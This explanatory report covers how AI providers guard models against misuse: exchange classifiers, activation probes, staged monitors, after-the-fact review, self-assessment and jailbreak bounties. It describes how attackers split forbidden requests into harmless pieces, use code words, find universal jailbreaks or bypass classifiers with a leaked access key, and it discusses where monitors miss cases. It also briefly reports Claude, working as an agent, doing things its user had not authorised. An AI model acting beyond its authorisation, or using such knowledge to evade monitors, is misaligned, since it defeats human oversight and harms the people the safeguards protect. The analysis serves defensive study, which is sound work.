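Later testing exposed a weakness in having separate classifiers for questions and answers. Cunningham and colleagues describe two types of attack that exploited it. In one, the attacker broke a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. In the other, the model gave an answer that looked harmless without the question, which could, for example, define code words used in the answer.

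Such disguises often make the model less competent. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Its score fell to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. This drop makes the answers less useful to a novice, but the gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that weakens the model even less.

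Their remedy was an *exchange classifier*, which scores the question first and then rescores the whole exchange so far as the answer grows. Their existing input classifier worked well in this role, so they didn't need a new training method. But a Haiku-sized model now had to process every answer, which a smaller model had done before, so the system used 50% more compute than the first-generation design.

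### Cheap checks first

To reduce computation, the team used a small classifier, about a third the size of the main one, to score every exchange and pass only those that looked suspicious to the main classifier. The small classifier didn't block anything itself, so a false alarm used some extra computing but didn't cause a refusal. The team could therefore set it to be very sensitive, and it passed on about 10% of traffic.

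In this arrangement, the small classifier uses about 33% of the compute needed to run the main classifier on everything, and the main one uses about 10%. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the arrangement reduced the exchange classifier's compute use by a factor of 5.4. The small classifier now accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute, so the next reduction had to come from there.

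The researchers replaced it with a *linear probe*, which reuses computation the guarded model has already done. As a model processes text, it computes numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. For Google's openly available Gemma 3 27B, a probe on every layer would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

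So simple a calculation is prone to false alarms, and the team made two changes to its training. They averaged the score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word couldn't trigger it. They also changed how much each position counts in the training error. Suppose two answers open with the same paragraph on laboratory safety, and only one goes on to forbidden instructions. Ordinary training labels the shared paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, which pushes the probe towards 50% on text that is perfectly innocent. The new method weights the error at token *t* by

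*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(*z*ₛ/τ)

where *z*ₜ is the averaged score before its conversion into a probability, *s* runs over all the positions in the exchange, and τ controls how strongly the high scores dominate. Positions that the probe scores as harmless then count for almost nothing, so it can give the opening paragraph a low score without penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless answer counts heavily, as it should, because one alarm can end the answer.

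The team tested the probe on about 7,000 stored exchanges from human attackers whose work they had never used for training. It missed about 1.4% of the attacks, which was better than the small classifier and nearly as good as the one built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone, because their mistakes were more independent of each other than those of two ordinary classifiers.

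Anthropic adds that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its final output. The people who wrote the stored exchanges were presumably not trying to fool a probe, so those exchanges are weak evidence for this claim, and attacks on the complete system are a better test.

### What the next generation achieved

In the complete system, the probe scores every exchange on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and escalates about 5.5% of them to the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic ran the system from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on the result. The system would have refused 0.05% of requests, less than 1% of those the probe escalated.

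The table shows how each design performed in the tests by Cunningham and colleagues. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Model it guarded | Computing cost (first-generation design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
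| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is lower cost. The final system needs about a fortieth as much computing as the exchange classifier. Anthropic says it adds roughly 1% to the cost of serving Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. Opus 4 is an expensive model, so the percentage would presumably be higher for a cheaper one.

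The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the original study to 0.05%. Compared with the rebuilt first-generation design in the table, which had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, the drop is about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate designs. These refusal rates are all low, and some of the refusals may have been correct.

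The robustness results are encouraging but rest on very few events. In an estimated 1,736 hours, attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system, after 30 hours of work. At the first-generation rate, the same number of attempts would have produced three or four. Even at that rate, if the discoveries were independent, attackers would find one or none by chance about one time in nine. The designs also guarded different models, and the team changed the questions and rewards between rounds.

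Results for universal jailbreaks show the same pattern. Four attacks got the first-generation design to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, after an average of 27 hours. One attack achieved this against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. In the bounty programmes, nobody achieved it against either of the designs that use less compute. However, experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with a small and a large classifier, using automated tools and considerable effort. The final system was tested with the same kind of bounty, so it may also have universal jailbreaks that the bounty missed.

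### OpenAI's staged monitors

OpenAI also runs a check that uses little compute before one that uses more. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, contains OpenAI's most detailed recent description of this process. A fast classifier first identifies conversations about biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. In those conversations, a *safety reasoner*, a language model that OpenAI has trained to apply a written classification of threats, assigns each answer to a category and blocks it if the risk is high.

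For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor the model's activations, much as Anthropic's probe does. When they detect a suspicious pattern, the system pauses the answer while the safety reasoner checks it, then either blocks the rest or lets it continue. Only users with a flagged answer wait, so OpenAI can use a slower second check than it could run on everyone.

In the first stage, OpenAI's fast classifier checks for a topic, while Anthropic's probe checks for harm. A topic is easier to recognise, and a microbiologist may never notice that all their questions go to the second stage. But a well-disguised question might not look like biology at all, and then the second-stage reasoner would never receive it. The activation classifiers may catch some of these questions.

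OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, gives the recall of the same two-stage design on the GPT-5.6 models:

| | Questions | Answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

OpenAI built the test from difficult cases, including borderline ones from real traffic and others from its own investigators, so the monitors would probably catch a larger share of ordinary violations. If the overall figure counts a case as caught when either check flags it, the biology checks complement each other fairly well. In cybersecurity, checking the questions as well as the answers adds less than one percentage point, so the two checks must miss almost the same cases.

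Cybersecurity is also the harder subject to filter. OpenAI lets ordinary users find flaws in code with the model's help, but blocks them from running large-scale automated searches for flaws or chaining several exploits unless they have special access. The monitor therefore has to judge how far the work goes, even though the first steps of permitted and forbidden work can look identical.

The recall table has no matching false-positive rate, but OpenAI acknowledges that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol hinder harmless users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. It estimates that these safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models.

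The biosecurity organisation SecureBio used its own set of biology requests to measure the trade-off between blocking harmful requests and allowing harmless ones. With its safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, compared with about 1% for Sol. These figures include refusals by the model itself as well as by its filters.

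### Attacks on OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI also searched automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, using more than 700,000 GPU hours. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. The jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, unlike the disguises that Anthropic had tested on science questions. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model completed 10.0% of the tasks at first, and none after OpenAI changed the defences.

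The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had more success. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours, and the jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. Some worked on long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks it learned about, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

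The institute's testers could read the safety reasoner's chain of thought (its written working), the exact wording of the policy and the classifiers' verdicts as they appeared. A real attacker has none of this, so "within hours" overstates how easily an outsider would succeed. The result still shows that the filters depend partly on attackers not knowing how they work. The institute's time and the 30 hours in Anthropic's bounty aren't a fair basis for ranking the two companies, because the testers had different access and skills, and Anthropic's questions concerned weapons of mass destruction.

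Astra did better in the tests that OpenAI reported in September. Four private organisations, which also received feedback on blocking decisions, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for extending what the model would do while preserving its abilities. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. It expects any model of this kind to have some universal jailbreaks, and aims to ensure that finding them takes considerable time and effort.

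### The limits of a single conversation

Anthropic's exchange classifier scores an answer in the context of the conversation around it, and OpenAI's system scans the messages in a conversation. Both can therefore catch a user who starts with innocent questions and gradually moves towards forbidden ones in the same chat, as several of Anthropic's invited attackers tried to do. Long conversations are harder to judge. Cunningham and colleagues cut the stored exchanges in their probe tests to 20,000 tokens, so the results provide little evidence of how the probes would perform on an agent that works for hours.

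When the user opens a new chat, the classifier has no access to questions from earlier chats or their scores. OpenAI notes in its threat model for Astra that a user can combine individually permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools". For accounts it already considers high-risk, OpenAI makes the model refuse more and gives its monitors more context, but something other than the real-time classifier must first identify those accounts.

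## Asynchronous monitoring: reading conversations after the answer

Asynchronous monitoring is the review of conversations after the user has the answer, so it can take longer than real-time classification. The provider can use a larger model to read a whole day's conversations together and have a person decide the difficult cases.

Asynchronous monitoring also hides detection from the attacker, who may notice nothing until the provider closes the account. When a real-time filter blocks a request, the attacker knows at once that the wording failed and can try another.

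How much harm a late review can prevent depends on how long the misuse lasts. If a gang uses a model to run a romance scam for six months, a review after two days can still prevent most of the harm, but it comes too late to stop an intruder who needed only one working exploit.

For many kinds of misuse, providers rely mainly on asynchronous monitoring and the model's own refusals. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers for many types of policy violation, but the company blocks Claude's responses entirely in only a few kinds of cases. This is understandable, because a filter that blocked every message a romance scammer might send would also block many ordinary love letters.

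### From a flag to a ban

Suppose a customer's software requests 300 affectionate messages from Claude in one day. All are in the voice of the same invented woman, and each mentions a different man's job, family and savings. A biological or cyber classifier isn't designed to catch these messages. After Claude has written several of them, an automated monitor labels the conversation as probable fraud and gives it high priority for human review.

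The provider then has to decide which flags deserve attention. Anthropic's older statement, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, describes rules and thresholds that trigger automatic action or a review, and a queue of cases for human reviewers. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), says that Anthropic now groups flags by customer organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to the safety team.

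A reviewer who opens the case has to consider innocent explanations. The customer might be a charity that teaches people to recognise romance scams, or a studio writing dialogue for a game. Those explanations don't fit if the conversations also contain replies from real men and instructions for moving their money.

The reviewer can choose a mild or a severe response. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, the company may warn a user it suspects of a violation, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access. It can also disable a single feature. Before releasing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found in tests that it could help people produce and spread spam, so the company added a way to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

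If the scam looks organised, investigators take over. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how they work out what the people behind an operation did, identify them where the evidence allows, and ban the accounts involved. They share their findings with governments and other partners when they consider them relevant. 凤凰网 reports that in one case Anthropic found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer and sent the evidence to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States.

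A ban removes only the accounts the provider knows about, so when OpenAI acted against scammers in the Cambodian town of Poipet in August 2026, it also blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

Human reviewers also audit the classifiers. This may matter more than any single decision, because a badly written rule causes the same error in every similar conversation. The reviewers do not have to work for the provider. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports on a system in public beta since November that flags misuse while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

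### Looking for misuse that nobody has defined

A classifier is designed to detect kinds of violations that someone has already described. To find new kinds, Anthropic uses a tool that groups conversations into broad topics without showing analysts the individual conversations. An analyst might notice, for example, that a group of requests for official-looking parking fines has suddenly appeared, which would be worth investigating even if no rule mentions parking fines.

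Anthropic also uses *hierarchical summarisation*, mainly to monitor Claude's computer use and possible cyberattacks. A model summarises each interaction, then analyses the summaries together for signs of misuse by the account. For example, an account might use Claude to write 400 comments on a local election under 40 names. The summary of any one comment would be something like "writes a short comment in favour of a candidate", which looks harmless, but all 400 summaries together would suggest an influence campaign.

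Both tools lose detail. If the first summary leaves out the one strange phrase in a conversation, the later analysis can't recover it without going back to the original. Clustering also favours common patterns, so a lone person asking about a pathogen will probably go unnoticed in a large group of biology students. These methods are therefore best at finding large-scale misuse, while finding rare and severe misuse still requires a classifier built to detect it.

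Investigators add information from outside the conversations. They compare an account's activity with normal patterns to find unusual spikes, and check their own data against public code repositories and industry reports. They also monitor social media and hacker forums.

Findings from asynchronous monitoring can improve the real-time layer. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards or its investigators had identified them. It concluded that high-risk users now stood out for how they organised the AI's work, and no longer for their technical skill. The company then updated Claude's classifiers to detect the most dangerous users and extended its probes to cover the behaviour it had found.

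### Self-assessment

A separate monitor has to read each conversation from the beginning, which takes a lot of compute if the monitor is a large model. In October 2026, Anthropic described a method that uses less compute, in which Claude itself judges each conversation right after it replies (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*).

The system adds a short instruction after Claude's answer, asking it to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then produces a compact assessment with five parts:

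- a judgement on whether the user may have asked for something harmful;
- the category of harm;
- a score for how urgently a person should look at the case;
- a note of any refusal by Claude;
- a reason, in one sentence.

The user doesn't see any of this, and according to 凤凰网, the assessment isn't added to the conversation Claude reads before its next answer.

The method adds little computation because Claude has already processed the conversation. A language model stores intermediate results for every token in a KV cache, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text before writing each new one. For a conversation of 20,000 tokens, a separate monitor would have to process all 20,000, while Claude only has to process the added instruction and write a few more tokens. 凤凰网 reports that the method adds less than 2% to computation on real traffic, similar to the roughly 1% that Anthropic reports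 for its newest real-time classifiers, which cover a much narrower set of harms.

According to 凤凰网, Anthropic trained Claude for this task in two stages. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. The training counted errors only in the assessment, not in the user's request or the answer before it, so that Claude would learn to judge harmful conversations without learning to continue them. In the second stage, Claude practised in simulated conversations and was scored on six points, including whether it chose the right category of harm, whether it correctly recorded a refusal, and how close its priority score came to the stronger model's.

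Larger models are much better at catching violations. In a test of four model sizes described by 凤凰网, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false-positive rate. A provider that upgrades its main model therefore also gets a better monitor.

In another experiment, the researchers removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data. Recall on the missing category barely fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. This is some of the best evidence that the method could find kinds of misuse its developers didn't anticipate. But fraud and hacking must have appeared often in Claude's earlier training data, so a truly new kind of misuse would be a harder test.

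Anthropic has used self-assessment since June 2026. Zhang and colleagues write that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed and helped improve the company's other classifiers. In one case in September, 凤凰网 reports, a gang used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate romance and investment scams. The system has also recorded cases in which Claude itself, working as an agent, did things its user had not authorised.

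Reviewers can also adapt the instruction to a particular customer. If a team has permission to look for flaws in one open-source program, an administrator can add that program to a list of permitted targets. Claude then accepts work on that target and still flags attacks on anything else. This could help with the vetted tester whose purpose changes, since the monitor would compare each day's work with the approved scope, but not if the tester had put a false target on the list.

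### What the 78% and 94% measure

On Claude Fable 5, at a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of those that the stronger classifier gives high priority. The conversations that self-assessment misses are therefore mostly the less serious ones, as rated by the stronger classifier.

The stronger classifier is a large model with written instructions, and it also makes mistakes. Suppose it finds 80 of every 100 harmful conversations. Self-assessment then catches 78% of those 80, or about 62. It may also catch some of the other 20, but the test would count those as false positives. If both models miss a disguised harmful conversation, it doesn't appear in the results.

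This last possibility deserves some weight because Anthropic trained Claude to assess conversations by imitating a stronger Claude model, and 凤凰网 notes that it would inherit that model's blind spots. If the stronger model or a close relative also produced the labels used to score Claude, a high score partly reflects how well Claude imitates. A sample labelled independently by human experts would better test whether the flags are right, although the experts would need to read an enormous number of ordinary conversations to find a few dozen serious ones.

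### Whether a deceived model can judge itself

The developer Andrew O'Shei raises a more basic objection in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (2026). O'Shei points out that a small separate classifier may understand less, but the attacker's prompt has not already misled it. Self-assessment creates what O'Shei calls "a circular dependency", because it uses the same model with the jailbreak still in its context. A false story about a licensed toxicologist that persuaded Claude to answer could also persuade it that the answer was harmless.

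One reply is that answering and assessing are different tasks. A model may answer a question that it would recognise as harmful if asked directly whether it was. The attacker designed the prompt to get an answer, but the instruction to assess comes from Anthropic afterwards and covers the complete exchange. The attacker also can't see the assessment, which makes it hard to practise against.

The published evidence supports this reply only in part. 凤凰网 reports a test in which the researchers used self-assessment to block attacks in real time. The attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because they could see which attempts failed and adjust them. So people who get feedback can often get Claude to answer and then to approve its own answer. Anthropic runs the method in the background partly to deny them that feedback.

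The 78% and 94% don't settle the matter either, because self-assessment flags harmful requests whether or not Claude refused them, and when Claude refused, nobody had deceived it. Recall among conversations in which a jailbreak had worked would be more relevant, and it could be considerably lower. The large cases found since June are also weak evidence, because a customer who sends 100,000 abusive requests is not necessarily skilled at deceiving Claude.

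Still, the objection applies mainly when self-assessment is used alone. Zhang and colleagues present self-assessment as an additional layer, and O'Shei expects companies to combine self-checks with external controls "that the model cannot talk itself out of".

### Rare harms and false flags

A 1% false-positive rate is far too high for people to read every flag. Suppose users have 10 million conversations with a model and 100 of them are seriously harmful. A monitor with 94% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 94 of the harmful conversations and about 100,000 of the others.

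The provider can send everything the first monitor flags to a second one. If the second has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it flags about 85 of the 94 harmful conversations and about 100 of the 100,000 harmless ones.

| | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 94 | about 100,000 | about 0.1% |
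| Both checks | about 85 | about 100 | about 46% |

At five minutes per conversation, reading the first group would take more than 8,000 hours, and reading the second would take about 15. The provider would miss about nine harmful conversations by reading only the second group, but that is a worthwhile tradeoff if nobody could have read the whole first group anyway.

The calculation assumes, probably too optimistically, that the two checks make mistakes independently. The second monitor receives the 100,000 harmless conversations that looked most suspicious, such as crime novels, toxicology lectures and lessons on computer security, rather than a random sample. If it wrongly flags 5% of these, 5,000 harmless conversations remain and fewer than one flag in fifty is correct. Shared mistakes about harmful conversations have a milder effect. If the second check's ten misses include the six that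 the first missed, 90 harmful conversations reach a reviewer, slightly more than if the mistakes were independent.

Grouping flags by account can also remove false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of conversations at random, an honest user with 20 conversations a day would get three or more flags in a day only about once in a thousand days. But false flags aren't random, and a nurse who often asks about overdoses may get several every day.

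Test results can hide this problem when the test contains too many harmful cases. Anthropic tested a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons on synthetic data. It detected 94.8% of the harmful questions with no false positives, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test questions were harmful, whereas in real traffic almost none are. A test can also be too small to reveal a significant error rate. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 1,000 harmless questions could still have a false-positive rate as high as about 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 false flags in 10 million conversations.

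A review by Anthropic shows how selective a provider's flagging has to be. After Anthropic discovered that its contractors' conversations had run without biological classifiers, it had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during the period. Of about 133 million chats, Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, according to The Next Web, or about nine in a million. Anthropic traced 757 of these to its own teams and 378 to other red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

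The same review would have produced more than a million flags at a false-positive rate of 1%. The stricter setting made the work manageable, but the reassuring result now depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed. The review was possible only because the raw transcripts still existed. The setting that switched off the filters had also switched off the recording of flagged traffic, so no reviewer had received an alert.

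In 2025, offline monitoring was one of Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic still listed the measure in its February 2026 Risk Report but said it had "de-emphasized" it, because it had not found it "actionable enough to prioritize". The company gave no further reason, but the rarity of biological misuse may help explain the change. Monitoring would be hard to act on if it mostly produced false alarms about students, or if the real attempts it found had already been blocked by the real-time classifiers. Self-assessment, which Anthropic introduced four months after the report, also covers much more common kinds of misuse, so there is more for it to find.

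### What the companies' investigators have found

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and *distillation* (using one model's answers to train a copy or a rival). The people involved ranged from suspected state groups and spyware companies to individuals with political motives. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* lists cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, and reports that Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models.

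The largest cyber cases show how much investigators can learn from stored conversations. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used Claude in nearly every part of its work, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its tools and rebuilt any that had been detected. Because the group planned its operations with Claude, Anthropic could identify more than 20 organisations the group had targeted, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

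Criminals with suspected links to the extortion group ShinyHunters moved much faster. At one software company they went from first access to bulk theft within hours, and at another victim they used a single stolen credential to take full control of its cloud systems in about three hours. A monitor that collects its flags every night would have found these attacks after the data was stolen. The same criminals spent about three weeks using an AI access key stolen from one victim, which should have been long enough for a monitor to detect the change in the customer's behaviour.

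Nearly all the cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos models apart from one case of distillation, and it notes that safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards are a plausible explanation, but access also matters, since only selected partners could use Mythos for part of the period. People who misused the strongest models may also have been better at avoiding detection. In biology, Anthropic has responded to its findings by adding stronger limits to its latest models, WDBO reports.

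OpenAI's latest report, from 8 October 2026, covers two influence operations. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian group that ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The centre's local employees apparently did honest research without knowing whom they worked for. An Iranian group used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications. Both groups used VPNs to hide their locations, and OpenAI banned their accounts.

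The Russian group mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior on the campaign's progress, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). It also used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, but in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators create the campaign's content with its models. A propaganda filter would therefore have had little to block, while an investigator reading the account afterwards had the operators' own description of their work. The operators may have exaggerated their success because they were reporting to a superior. OpenAI nevertheless rated the operation Category 5, higher than any it had disrupted before, and some of the false claims had spread widely enough to draw official denials.

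The Iranian group's first known article appeared in July 2025 and its last in October 2026, so it had been publishing for more than a year when OpenAI announced the bans. In August 2026, OpenAI had also banned Russian accounts that promoted a different think tank, and some of that think tank's supposed researchers said it had falsely claimed them as members (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*).

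None of these reports can show how common misuse is, because they contain only what the companies caught and chose to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it selected the most notable and novel ones. In the published version, Anthropic gives influence operations 40 pages and scams and fraud four, but page counts are a poor guide to how often each occurs. Account numbers are not much better. According to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026), OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to a single attempt to distil its model. That is about eighteen times as many as Anthropic banned for cyber misuse in the year it studied. If next year's reports describe twice as many cases, the cause could be more misuse, better monitoring or a decision to publish more.

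Discoveries by outsiders give a rough idea of what the companies' monitors may miss. *Crypto Scammer Uses Claude Code on 100K+ Numbers in Vishing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 found a criminal who had used Claude Code in a cryptocurrency scam aimed at more than 100,000 phone numbers. Anthropic may have noticed the same person independently. A clearer case comes from C4ADS, a research organisation that investigates illicit networks. Its investigation of the tools used in scam compounds led OpenAI to cut off one tool's access to its models, according to *Before the First Click* (Kolobrodova, 2026).

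## Post-hoc jailbreak detection: finding and closing a working attack

Providers use post-hoc jailbreak detection to find flaws in their safeguards, regardless of who discovered them or what they did with them, whereas asynchronous monitoring is mainly for finding people who are doing harm. A provider can stop a harmful user by closing their account, but to stop a jailbreak it has to change the safeguards for everyone.

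### A jailbreak without misuse, and misuse without a jailbreak

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with unusually strict filters against dangerous cyber work. Later that month, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak that made the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. They did no known harm with it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

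The US government learned of the finding and on 12 June put export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Banning accounts would not have helped, because the only known users of the jailbreak were the researchers who had written it up.

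The Russian group that ran a propaganda campaign and had ChatGPT write its progress reports is an example of the reverse. It needed no jailbreak for the reports, because ChatGPT would normally agree to write them.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) describes a case from Anthropic's August report. A few contractors found an exploit that gave them an access key for Claude Mythos Preview, which let them talk to the model without restrictions. Retraining a classifier would not have kept them out, because they had bypassed the classifiers. thezvi suspects that many people who claim to have beaten the classifiers also bypassed them.

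Jailbreaks and misuse also occur together. In *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, Mascellino (2026) reports that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. In such a case, a provider needs to fix the jailbreak, because the hacker could reuse it from new accounts, and also ban the existing accounts, because the hacker could use them to look for another jailbreak.

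### How a jailbreak comes to light

A provider can look for jailbreaks in its own traffic by running a slow, strong classifier over stored answers. If an answer contains forbidden instructions, the safeguards have failed, and the user's messages probably show how. In 2025 Anthropic planned to use offline monitoring this way. It was also paying people to attack the system, and planned to measure how many of their successful attacks the monitors detected.

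Anthropic has since given offline monitoring less priority for biological weapons, so it presumably relies more on others to report jailbreaks. The drawback is that a classifier scanning traffic can find jailbreaks that nobody reports.

The main way to get people to disclose jailbreaks is a *bug bounty*, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. Anthropic runs its programme through HackerOne. Accepted participants get free access to a copy of the model with its filters on, and try to extract answers to eight harmful biological questions. An automated grader checks how informative the answers are. Because participants work on this copy, Anthropic can watch their attempts and train on them, including the failed ones. The programme has averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025.

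Rewards for finding jailbreaks have risen. Anthropic offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak in May 2025. Its February 2026 Risk Report gives a maximum of $45,000, although its help page *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives $35,000. OpenAI earlier offered a bounty for a single jailbreak that would get GPT-5.5 to answer five biosafety questions without triggering moderation (heise online, *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*). In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000.

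Some developers don't pay for jailbreak reports. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), DeepSeek had no bug bounty programme in July 2025, Google's excluded jailbreaks, and Meta's covered only privacy and security problems such as the extraction of training data.

Anthropic calculated that $26,000 for 50 hours of skilled work comes to $520 an hour. That is good pay for someone who succeeds, but few people do, so the company also pays smaller sums for jailbreaks that work on only some of the questions. The bounty also has to compete with what criminals would pay, so Anthropic has outside firms look for jailbreaks on sale. It says it may raise the bounty if those jailbreaks are worth more than it offers.

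Both companies require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's forbids them to reveal a jailbreak without permission even after the company has fixed it. This keeps working methods off public forums, including fixed jailbreaks that may still work on another company's model. It also prevents outsiders from counting the jailbreaks or checking how quickly Anthropic fixed them.

A jailbreak report is useful only if the company acts on it. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), published on 5 December, relays a researcher's complaint that Anthropic does not answer emails about jailbreaks the researcher and colleagues described in July. The researcher says these jailbreaks still work. This is one person's account, and Anthropic may consider the jailbreaks minor, since it expects many minor ones. A confidential programme makes such complaints hard to settle.

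Government teams also attack the safeguards, with more access than bounty hunters get. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks that disguised harmful text in ways tailored to Anthropic's defences. They also built an automated system that refined a weak jailbreak step by step into an effective universal one. Anthropic used both results to strengthen its filters.

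After reading the August 2026 Risk Report, thezvi concluded that the British institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels, and doubted that even the institute comes close to finding everything attackers could. If so, more than 100 bounty hunters a month are missing jailbreaks that a small expert team can find. Anthropic plans to make its internal red team better at finding jailbreaks than all its bounty participants combined. That would be a real improvement, but the British institute may be a harder standard to meet.

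Finally, Anthropic pays threat-intelligence firms to watch forums and black markets, where there is plenty of talk about jailbreaks. Within a week of the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, ZeroFox had found people discussing alleged jailbreaks of newly released models and had also seen offers on Telegram for older Claude models (*LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web*, 2026).

The seller of an alleged jailbreak may have nothing that works, and the provider can't know until it obtains the method and tests it. Finding no jailbreaks is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its vendors had found no universal jailbreaks in private spaces, but acknowledged that the vendors might have failed to get into the right ones.

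### Deciding which jailbreaks are urgent

A provider that receives many reports has to decide which to fix first. With partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It adds up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different offensive tasks it works on;
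- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker could learn of it.

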